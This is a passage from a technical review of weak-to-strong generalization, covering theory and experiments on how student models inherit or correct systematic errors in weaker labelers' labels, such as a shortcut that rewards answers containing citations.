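A student that could copy its supervisor completely may still do better than the supervisor if something interrupts the copying, and early stopping is the usual candidate. When a linear student starts with its weights at zero and trains by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, it learns each independent feature at its own speed ψ. At time t, its weight on a feature is 1 − e^(−ψt) times the feature's weight in the labels.

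If the student with all three features learns q at speed 1 and length at speed 0.01, then at t = 5 it has learned 99% of the labels' weight on quality but only 5% of their weight on length. Its risk is about 1.00, half the labelers' risk, though it would rise to 2 if training continued.

Now suppose that length is the easy feature, with speed 1, and quality, q, has speed 0.1. At t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the weight on length and 39% of the weight on q, and its risk is 3.46. With more training the risk falls steadily toward 2 but never goes below it, so no stopping time produces a student better than the labelers. Early stopping filters out whatever the student learns slowly. Experiments with planted length errors can show which case is closer to real models.

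In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study the favorable case in two-layer networks whose bottom layer is random and fixed. A more capable network is a wider one. Their supervisor learns from unlimited correct labels, so its errors come only from being narrow. A wider student can beat the supervisor if training stops early, but otherwise it replicates the supervisor's mistakes. Even with the best stopping time, the student's error can't be much smaller than the square of the supervisor's error, both measured as a fraction of the target's size. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's could fall to about 0.01.

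Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how an infinitely wide student performs at every stopping time. As training continues, the student learns more of the target but also more of the error from the supervisor's particular random features. With unlimited training, its error equals the supervisor's. They show that stopping at the right time can achieve the squared improvement when the target has a single level of complexity. A target with both simple and complex parts may need a different stopping time for each, so the improvement can be smaller. Their results for networks rest on an unproved approximation, but it matches their simulations closely.

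In these networks, early stopping works because the student learns the target before it learns the more complex patterns in the supervisor's error. If a labeling shortcut is easier to detect than the target, the student could learn the shortcut first.

Early stopping might also preserve pretrained knowledge that the labels leave out. Suppose pretraining has already given the student a weight of 1 on subtle quality, s. The student unlearns this weight and learns length at speed 0.01, while still learning q at speed 1. At t = 5 its weight on s is still 0.95 and its risk is only about 0.005, so it comes close to the target even though its labels contain no information about subtle quality. With long training, however, the student may lose this knowledge.

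Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show that early stopping benefits nonlinear students as well as linear ones. Their artificial data contain easy and hard signals, like a dog's face and its tail in a photo. The supervisor, a linear network, can't use the hard signals, so it does no better than chance on examples that contain only those. It uses the easy signal to correctly label examples that contain both kinds. A nonlinear student can learn the hard signal from these examples and then correct the supervisor on examples that contain only hard signals. With plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero test error while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. If it trains until it fits them all, its test error returns to near the supervisor's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measured similar overfitting in language models.

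The mistakes in that setup are unusually easy to correct because the supervisor's answers on the hard examples depend on irrelevant noise, while many other examples show what the hard signal means. Labels that follow the citation rule do not contradict one another in this way.

Ridge regression also limits copying. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that it can change how quickly error falls as data grow. The student may reach the best possible rate even if the supervisor's error doesn't approach zero with more data, but it can't improve the rate if the supervisor's settings are optimal. Much of the gain therefore comes from correcting for the supervisor's poor tuning, and people who apply a mistaken guideline perfectly make no such error for the student to correct.

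Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *What Makes a Strong Model?* for students trained on one example at a time. They find that these students filter out much of the noise from the supervisor's own training, but copy it for features the students have already learned. The student is also limited by what the supervisor's features can't express.

Finally, a student may have too few labels to copy its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the supervisor and the student identical features and train both to completion with no penalty on large weights. The student has fewer labels than features, so many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and training leads to the smallest weights that do. The student learns too little of the target if it has very few labels, and it also learns the supervisor's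 noise if it has too many. In between, it can beat a supervisor that is no less capable, though the size of this useful range depends on the noise and on how the features vary. When the student is wider than the supervisor, more labels still hurt in some cases, but in others they help as long as the student is wide enough. As evidence that too many labels can also hurt beyond linear models, the paper cites a study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually erased the stronger model's advantage.

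By contrast, Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, describe a classification problem in which the supervisor is barely better than chance, but more of its labels take the student from random guessing to almost perfect accuracy. The student can represent everything the supervisor has learned and fits every label, yet it doesn't copy the supervisor's overall behavior, so being able to represent an error isn't always enough to inherit it. In this problem, the student has far more features than labels, the true pattern is prominent among those features, and the supervisor's error is spread thinly over a great many of them. Wu and Sahai prove this result for idealized, normally distributed features. A labeling shortcut is importantly different because its error is concentrated in one pattern, which may be just as prominent to the student as the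 true one.

### Data with different mixes of groups

A student can also make errors because its training examples differ from its supervisor's. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data in which an irrelevant property usually accompanies the answer. For example, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, and the exceptions form the minority group. The student's features separate the animal from the background better than the supervisor's do.

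Let m₁ be the minority share in the supervisor's training data, m₂ the share in the student's data and m₃ the share in the test data. When the student has plenty of labels and encodes the groups in an entirely different way from the supervisor, their theorems reduce to

supervisor's risk = a × (p + (m₃ − m₁)² × D)

student's risk = a × (1 + (m₂ − m₁)² × D)

Here p, which is at least 2, measures how many dimensions the supervisor uses for group information, and D measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's features. The factor a is the variance of the noise in the supervisor's training labels, multiplied by the number of relevant features and divided by the number of those labels.

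The student's improvement therefore shrinks as the squared difference between m₂ and m₁ grows. Suppose p = 2, D = 20, m₁ = 0.4 and m₃ = 0.5. The supervisor's risk is then 2.2a. If the student's data also have a minority share of 0.4, its risk equals a, but if the share is 0.1, its risk is 2.8a, which is higher than the supervisor's. More labels from the same supervisor don't help. The student doesn't have access to the supervisor's group features, so it learns an average of the supervisor's predictions over its own data. That average is most reliable when the data have the same mix as the supervisor's training data, just as a line fitted to points is most reliable near their middle.

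The result has limited relevance to annotation guidelines because it describes a risk that more labels would remove. Every part of the risk is multiplied by a, so the whole risk would disappear if the supervisor had enough training labels, whereas a mistaken rule produces wrong labels no matter how many there are.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets in which the background or another irrelevant property usually matches the label. Exceptions made up between 0 and 5% of each original training set. They trained only the final layer of five pretrained vision models and called a model "stronger" if it was more accurate on the dataset, regardless of its size. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students improved more on it as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, students still beat it if their own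 data were equally unbalanced, but balancing their data reduced the gain, so a developer who balances only the student's data may end up with a smaller improvement.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less heavily. The method requires no group labels. It raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, data mix and model pair, with average relative improvements ranging from 4.3% on BFFHQ (faces) to 11.7% on ImageNet-9 (everyday objects). On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, accuracy on the worst-performing group improved by 21.1%.

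Both parts of the remedy helped, but choosing confident examples mattered more when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data and the student's data were balanced. On Waterbirds, skipping this selection lowered average accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while using the ordinary loss lowered it by 1.0. Liu and colleagues found that the confident examples contained fewer minority cases, which brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's. This benefit may not carry over to the citation rule, because a student that has learned to look for links could be most confident about false answers that contain one. Retraining on those answers would then reinforce the rule.

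### Choosing labels without knowing the target

Developers often have several sources of labels to choose from, such as different models or versions of a guideline. The identity shows why the most accurate source can be the wrong choice. Suppose one set of labels has an error that depends on the time of day when people did the work, and another has a smaller error that depends on the length of the answer. A reward model that is given only the answers can't represent the time of day, so with enough data it inherits almost none of the larger error, but it can inherit all of the smaller one.

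Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabeled data can settle the choice. In their example, u, z and v are independent coin flips, each equal to 1 or −1, and the student can represent u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 gives the labels 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v. The target is ½u + v in one possible world and its negative, −½u − v, in the other.

| | Target is ½u + v | Target is −½u − v |
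|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's risk | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Risk of a student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain over supervisor 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Everything a developer can observe without correct labels is the same in both worlds, including the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the predictions of any student trained on them. The misfit is 1 in both, yet training on supervisor 1 hurts the student in one world and helps it in the other. Any method of predicting which will happen is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Weighting the supervisors equally is the safest choice, with a student risk of 2.25 in either world, compared with 2 for the best weights.

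A few correct labels can help a lot. In this example, one noiseless label is enough because the two possible targets have opposite signs on every input. Real developers face more than two possibilities, but they still don't need to learn the whole target. To choose weights for k supervisors, they only need to estimate how the target correlates with the differences between the k students those supervisors would produce. That takes at most k − 1 numbers, however many features the students have. With n clean labels, the expected extra risk from imperfect weights is roughly proportional to (k − 1)/n.

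Deciding whether a student would beat its supervisor is a separate problem. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 clean labels were enough to decide this for every supervisor at once, with a 10% chance of any mistake, if the same statistical question applied to all of them. If the questions were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256 supervisors.

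Li and Cai show that randomly chosen clean labels may miss rare kinds of input where the choice matters most. If a guideline goes wrong on one answer in a thousand, 100 random clean labels have a 90% chance of containing no such case. A developer who knows how the guideline simplifies the target can do much better by looking for cases where the two conflict and having an expert label them.

### Using what the student already knows

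In label refinement, the developer shows the strong model some of the weak labels and asks it to produce better ones, which become the training data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) compares this with training directly on the weak labels. The paper treats the pretrained model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as different personas, and the weak labels as a flawed demonstration of the right concept.

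In this setting, both methods leave some error that more data can't remove. Direct training teaches the student the flaws in the demonstration. Refinement avoids some of these flaws because the strong model answers in its own way once it has inferred which concept the labels demonstrate. However, it usually still gives some weight to the wrong concepts. The remaining error is small when the weak labels clearly match one concept, and large when they resemble another.

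Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that does reach the target with enough data. It identifies the concepts in the strong model's outputs, finds the one that most resembles the weak labels, and uses the strong model's own version of it. They tested a simplified form by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from examples written by four weaker models. They clustered GPT-4o-mini's own answers and fine-tuned it on the cluster closest to the weak examples. It learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas direct training lowered accuracy and refinement transferred the persona only partly. This was a small test, and a persona is probably easier to recognize than the purpose of a guideline.

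The proof assumes that the weak version of each concept resembles its own strong version more than any other concept's strong version. A labeling shortcut can violate this assumption. The company's marks fit "this answer cites a source" better than "this answer is true", so if the model has both concepts, the procedure will pick citations, however well the model understands truth.

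## Experiments with weak models as labelers

The share of a labeler's errors that a pretrained language model learns depends on what the model already knows and how easily it can learn the errors, and only experiments can measure it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran the experiments that started this line of research in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). To study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, they used small language models as labelers in place of people. This made the experiments fast, and because the team had an answer key for every task, it could count the labeler's mistakes.

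### Three training runs

Each experiment involves three models. A small pretrained model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, with some errors. A larger pretrained model, the student, trains on those labels. A fresh copy of the larger model trains on correct labels instead, and its performance is the upper end of the gap that PGR measures.

"More capable" here means more pretraining, and the largest model used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

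The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets, made up of yes/no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model names the best next move. The third was reward modeling, in which the model predicts which of two replies to a ChatGPT user a person preferred.

| Task | What the student trained on | PGR | With larger students |
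|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Half of each dataset, up to two passes | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | 50,000 puzzles, five passes | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when supervisor and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | Half of OpenAI's comparisons, one pass | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low |

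Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, although they were trained only to match their supervisors' labels. But a positive PGR (performance gap recovered) doesn't mean that the labels helped. The chess students' pretraining data already included many chess games, and some large students trained by very weak supervisors ended up worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

In reward modeling, unlike the other tasks, the correct answers were the preferences of the people who compared replies for ChatGPT. A student with a PGR of 100% would predict those people's choices as well as a model trained on them directly, including any choices that came from labeling shortcuts. Some of the unrecovered gap may therefore come from labelers' habits that a student couldn't have guessed from a small model's labels. The experiment can't separate these habits from real differences in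 quality, and the team didn't explain the poor result.

Familiarity with the material seems to be part of the explanation. PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the team first trained the student to predict the text of all the replies, without labels showing which ones people preferred. Also stopping training at the best possible moment brought PGR to 30–40%.

### Getting worse within a single pass

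The reward-modeling students saw each comparison only once, but those far more capable than their supervisors still overfitted. Their accuracy on the human preferences rose, then fell well before the end of the single pass. They were learning their supervisors' general habits, which also misled them on new examples, whereas overfitting models usually memorize examples they have seen many times. Students only slightly more capable than their supervisors usually kept improving.

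Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modeling and 15 points on the language tasks. Finding that moment requires correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels still left PGR 10 points lower than with ideal stopping.

Agreement between students and supervisors also suggests that students copy their supervisors' errors. If a supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and its student gives the same answer on 80, they must share at least 10 wrong answers. In all three kinds of task, the rate of agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

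### Larger students repeat fewer errors

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did. The team found this surprising because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels. The result suggests that pretrained models may have difficulty learning the errors of other, smaller models from limited data.

Early stopping doesn't seem to explain why larger students agree less with their supervisors. The main text describes this trend as occurring without early stopping, but according to an appendix, training for the language students was stopped early based on their agreement with the weak labels. However, the chess and reward-modeling students were trained without early stopping and showed the same trend.

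The larger problem is that on yes/no questions, a model that knows more will repeat fewer of anyone's errors. Chess could provide better evidence because a student can choose a different wrong move from its supervisor's. However, the paper reports agreement between student and supervisor only across all chess puzzles, not separately for the ones the supervisor got wrong.

Both findings can be true because one follows a single student through training and the other compares students of different sizes. Suppose a large student repeats 25% of its supervisor's errors halfway through training and 35% at the end, while a small student repeats 60% throughout. The large student has overfitted but still repeats fewer errors than the small one. These experiments don't show whether a large student would still repeat fewer errors with ten or a hundred times as many labels.

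A prompting experiment supports the idea that large students mostly need to identify the task. On seven of the language tasks, the team put five weakly labeled examples into the prompt, without further training. For the largest models, this worked about as well as ordinary training on the weak labels, or better. Five examples are enough to identify many tasks, but they contain very little information about when the supervisor is wrong.

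### Errors that come from the labels

Goel and colleagues trained student models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, then compared them with copies of the same models trained on correct labels. They used 12 pairs of open models and 15 of OpenAI's language tasks.

Before training, the students were right 75.1% of the time on average. The supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks, were right 79.2% of the time. Training on the supervisors' labels brought the students to 82.5%, and training on correct labels brought them to 86.3%.

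When the supervisor was wrong and the copy trained on correct labels was right, the student gave the right answer 71.9% of the time. Because the tasks are yes/no questions, it gave the supervisor's wrong answer the other 28.1% of the time. Some of these wrong answers could come from chance differences between training runs, but many are probably errors the student learned from its labels. When the supervisor was right and the copy trained on correct labels was wrong, the student agreed with the supervisor 42.2% of the time. So imitating the supervisor also taught the students things they would have missed with correct labels.

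Goel and colleagues also measured how similar the supervisor's and student's answers were before training, using a version of error consistency that takes the models' probabilities into account. Students improved more on tasks where the answers were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant, which fits the idea that a student gains more from a labeler whose knowledge differs from its own.

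If so, models may become less useful as labelers for one another as they become more capable. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy and comparing only models from different developers.

### When the student has enough data to copy everything

In a much larger study, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on web text. They used distillation, in which a student learns to reproduce all the probabilities that its teacher assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Some students with more parameters than their teachers predicted the text better than the teachers did, but only when data were limited. As the researchers increased the teacher-labeled data from 8 billion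 to 512 billion tokens, the larger student's error eventually rose again until it matched the teacher's.

This matches the mathematical prediction for a student that can represent all of its labeler's errors, and Busbridge and colleagues give the same explanation.

Most labeling projects are a long way from this limit. The distillation students learned from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of the text to lose, and they received full probabilities for every token. OpenAI's chess students had only 50,000 puzzles, but they also had to match everything another language model does. Copying a simple labeling shortcut should take far less data. In OpenAI's tests with artificial errors, students overfit much faster when the errors followed a simple pattern.

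### Letting the student disagree

OpenAI's most successful remedy on the language tasks was a confidence loss, which rewards the student for being sure of its own answers even when the supervisor disagrees. The student first gives a probability that the answer is yes. The method rounds this to a definite 1 or 0, with a cut-off that makes half the answers in each batch yes, because the datasets contain equal numbers of both. It then mixes the rounded answer with the supervisor's label to produce a new training target:

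new target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and α is 0.75. If 0.8 is above the cut-off, the new target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary training would pull the student down toward 0.3, but the confidence loss keeps its answer at yes and raises the probability slightly. If the student had given yes a probability of 0.4, below the cut-off, the target would have been 0.075, which would have pushed it strongly toward no.

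The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The labels therefore have the most influence early in training, when the student is still learning what the task is.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It lowered students' agreement with the supervisor mainly on items the supervisor had got wrong. In a few settings, students matched the correct answers better than the labels they had trained on. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it.

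The confidence loss strengthens the student's existing tendencies, which helps only if they match the target. If a reward model already favors links, the loss would make it more confident that answers with links are good. Reducing imitation is also not enough by itself to improve accuracy. When the OpenAI team added random noise to the weak labels, students matched their supervisors less closely but did not become more accurate. Several standard ways of restraining a model during training, such as stronger penalties on large weights, brought no significant improvement either.

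EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with open models. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 labeled training data for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Four of the 25 datasets were uninformative because every model scored almost perfectly. On the other 21, Llama 3 scored higher than Qwen1.5.

The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. Training with it outperformed ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). This is consistent with OpenAI's results, which also showed little effect for models this close in capability. EleutherAI then tried retraining the student on its own improved labels and removing labels that conflicted with patterns in the student's internal activations. Neither gave consistent gains. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring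 out most of what a student of this size knows about these tasks.

### Correct answers inside the student

A student model that gives wrong answers may still contain the information needed to give right ones. To test this, the OpenAI team used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an answer from a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on correct labels and averaged the results over several language tasks.

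| What the researchers did with the large model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained a probe on the original model | 72% |
| Trained the model on weak labels, then trained a probe on it | 78% |
| Trained the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Training on the weak labels made the correct answers easier for a probe to read from the student's activations, even though some of those labels were wrong. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers after the same training. So at least some of the errors a student learns seem to affect how it uses its knowledge without erasing that knowledge.

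If a reward model has learned a labeling shortcut, a developer might be able to correct for the shortcut by leaving the model as it is and training a probe on answers that experts have checked. These answers would have to include conflict cases.

### Learning which labels to trust

A developer can also remove bad labels before training instead of changing how the student learns. OpenAI tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

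A more elaborate filter works much better. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a dataset with known answers to train a small neural network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether the supervisor's label was correct. They then used the network to rate the supervisor's labels on other datasets and trained the student only on the highest-rated ones.

In one test on multiple-choice questions about science and social situations, the supervisor was the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2, which answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. The student was the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2.

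| The student's training | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% |
| The same number of correct labels | 81.2% |

The student's PGR would be 83% after ordinary training, but it would already be 81% without any training because the untrained student performed much better than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure what share of the possible improvement over the untrained student each method achieves. By this measure, training on random weak labels achieved 12% and training on filtered labels achieved 96%.

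The effect of student size also depended on the model family, even with the same procedure and benchmarks. With random weak labels, recovery among the OLMo2 students fell from 91% at 1 billion parameters to 48% at 7 billion and 12% at 13 billion. Among Qwen3 students with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, it varied between 71% and 87%, with no steady decline as size increased.

In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used each student trained on filtered labels to supervise the next, moving up from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The final model solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest supervisor's filtered labels and 40.0% when it learned from the answer key. OpenAI had earlier found that a similar chain without a filter helped in chess but did little for language tasks and nothing for reward modeling.

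Beating the answer key is possible partly because the key is a simplification. It lists one best move per puzzle, and a chess program often rated the supervisor's supposedly wrong moves higher than the listed ones. Replacing the retained "wrong" labels with the listed moves made students perform slightly worse. Most of the benefit, though, came from which puzzles the filter selected.

Trust functions need correct labels from a related task, and they work less well when the task's format changes. If those labels come from a mistaken guideline, the function will learn to rate labels that repeat the guideline's errors as trustworthy. It also needs the labeler's activations, which a company can't get from human labelers. The nearest equivalent is information such as how long a person spent on an item, which Peters and colleagues used with moderate success to predict mistakes in search ratings.

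Other recent methods use different signs of reliability. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trains a classifier to identify questions that the strong model can answer by itself, and uses the model's own labels for those. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects a useful subset of weak labels for models that grade reasoning steps in biology. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learns how much weight to give each of several weak labelers. *REALM* (2026) scores each labeler's expertise as the probability that the labeler's answer is correct, so that a model doesn't treat careless and careful labelers alike.

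Weighting labelers differently helps when some are better than others. At the company with the citation rule, all the labelers are equally wrong on the same 200 answers, so no weighting would correct those marks. EleutherAI concludes that developers need a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision, because without one they can't confirm that a student has learned the right thing, even when it has. Li and Cai reached a similar conclusion mathematically about choosing between supervisors.

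### When the labelers are people

The OpenAI team warned that its results may be more optimistic than results with human labelers would be. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and future ones will probably be "very good at predicting what humans will think and say". The students in these experiments got no comparable practice at imitating small language models during pretraining. Larger students may have repeated fewer of their labelers' errors because those errors were unfamiliar, but human errors could be among the patterns a larger model has learned best.

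The students may also have had an unfair advantage, because their pretraining data probably included similar questions with human-written answers. The team tested this with image models. AlexNet, an older image classifier, labeled 40,000 pictures for two newer models that had learned from unlabeled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, and the two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, with PGRs of 58% and 42%. Students can therefore improve on a supervisor without having seen the task's answers in pretraining, though the experiment didn't test how easily they would imitate a person.

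OpenAI suggested using third-grade children as supervisors to see whether the results would be similar, but left this to future work. Few such experiments have used human labelers since.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a method that trains a pretrained model on its own labels, which are chosen to be consistent with one another. The experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to check solutions to math problems, and the 70-billion-parameter version to judge truthfulness and compare replies from an assistant. In all three tasks, training on the model's own labels worked about as well as training on the benchmark's correct labels, and better than training on labels from crowd workers. The crowd workers' labels therefore kept these models below what they could already do, but the comparison doesn't show whether the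 cause was random mistakes or a shared shortcut.

*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) offers a clearer sign of systematic error. Labelers had to find statements in reviews about what a product can be used for. Experts found them in about 30% of the training reviews, while workers from two labeling companies found them in 24% and 18%. Both companies' workers missed these statements more often than the experts did, and a model can learn that pattern. Models trained on either company's labels did significantly worse than models trained on labels from experts, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

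Every model trained in the product-review comparison was the same small version of T5, and the Anthropic study used one size of Llama for each task. So neither study can show whether a larger model would have repeated the human labelers' mistakes more or less often.

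## Experiments with a planted rule

When people label the data, researchers often can't tell which mistakes came from a shared rule and which were slips. If researchers plant a wrong rule themselves, they know which labels are wrong and why, and they can write as many cases as they need where the rule conflicts with the correct answer. Planted rules tend to be cruder than real guidelines, but they make it easier to compare models.

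### Equal numbers of errors in different places

An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tests whether the pattern of a labeler's errors matters when the number of errors stays the same. For each language dataset, the OpenAI team started from correct labels and reversed enough of them to match a small model's accuracy. In one version they reversed labels at random. In others they reversed the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions a strong model answered with the least confidence, or those it answered correctly with the most confidence.

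PGR varied widely between these versions, although the labels were equally accurate in all of them. When the errors were random, students often kept improving until the end of training, because they learned the signal in the labels without learning the errors. When the errors were a small model's own, students often overfitted partway through, as in the main experiments. They overfitted much sooner when the errors fell on the longest questions. A labeler's accuracy therefore poorly predicts how well its student will perform, as Li and Cai later proved for simpler models.

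To reproduce the labels in that last version, a student has to work out the right answer and then reverse it whenever the question is long. The citation rule doesn't require working out the right answer, so if students learned the longer procedure quickly, they would probably learn the citation rule at least as quickly.

The team also built a case in which the student could copy its supervisor perfectly. They recorded the internal activations of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of the recorded features, while the student could use those features and others. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct labels and labeled another 13,000 for the student.

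The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right, so the students were repeating their supervisors' errors. When the team replaced the supervisors' labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the students became much more accurate than the labels. A third test combined the two kinds of error by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the noise. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the formula for inherited risk predicts.

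Finally, the team made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, PGR was only 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The loss still helped on several tasks.

Like a link in an answer, the hint is visible in the text and predicts every label. The students had enough knowledge of the original tasks to do well with the confidence loss, but ordinary training still led them to rely on the hint. Pretrained knowledge may therefore do little to stop a model from learning an easy rule that fits all the labels. The average doesn't show whether larger students relied on the hint more than smaller ones.

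### Labels that fit two rules

A different kind of experiment uses conflict cases only for testing. This shows which rule a model tends to learn when the training labels fit more than one.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced 20 such tasks, known as MSGS, by pairing four grammatical features with five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while every negative sentence has neither. A model could learn either rule from the roughly 10,000 training sentences. Each test sentence has only one of the two features, and the correct label always depends on the grammatical one.

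The more capable models here were those pretrained on more text. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. They allowed smaller models for the smaller amounts of text, so model size may explain part of the difference in results.

They first checked that the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that predicted the label. Most could, even with little pretraining, although two of the grammatical features required about 100 million words. But the models didn't always use the features they could represent. When both rules fit every training example, only RoBERTa-base favored grammar with any regularity, and it still often chose the surface rule.

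Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples, meaning conflict cases whose labels followed the grammar.

| Pretraining text | Rule learned without counterexamples | Counterexamples needed before grammar began to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
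| About 30 billion words | Mixed, more often grammar | Often none |

The results depended on the surface feature. Even without counterexamples, most models followed grammar rather than sentence length, but they strongly favored title case over grammar. When title case was paired with one grammatical feature, RoBERTa-base needed counterexamples in 0.1% of the data, or 10 sentences, before it switched to grammar, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1%.

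The finding about length seems to conflict with OpenAI's, since OpenAI's students quickly learned errors that depended on length. But a model could fit the MSGS labels without using length, whereas it could fit OpenAI's labels only by using it. A tendency to ignore a surface feature may not help when fitting the labels requires that feature.

### How easily a model finds each rule

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose that when a model can represent two features, which one it uses depends on how easy each is to extract from the pretrained model and on how many counterexamples the training data contain.

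They measure ease of extraction by training a classifier to detect a feature and counting the bits needed to transmit the feature's labels with the classifier's help. If the classifier soon becomes accurate, few bits are needed. They divide the bit count for the shortcut by the bit count for the target, so a higher ratio means the target is relatively easier to extract.

In an artificial task, a small network without pretraining classified sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was whether a sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect as the shortcut, counterexamples in 0.1% of 200,000 training sequences were enough to eliminate errors. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took about a thousand times as many bits, the network kept relying on the shortcut even when counterexamples were a large part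 of the data.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on 20 tasks about English grammar, each starting from 2,000 sentences. The ratio predicted how well the models did, with correlations of 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. The correlation was 0.14 for a network that had only pretrained word vectors. These correlations are across tasks, and the study didn't vary how extractable a feature was to see whether the model's behavior changed. It also compared different kinds of model, not different sizes of the same one.

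The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, using a separate model to score how positive the text was. The correct tone depended on a feature of the prompt, such as whether it began with a rating above 6 out of 10, and a second feature served as the shortcut. The harder the target feature was to extract, the more counterexamples GPT-2 needed before it earned high rewards on conflict cases. Three tasks of increasing difficulty needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the data. These figures exclude training runs that failed on ordinary prompts.

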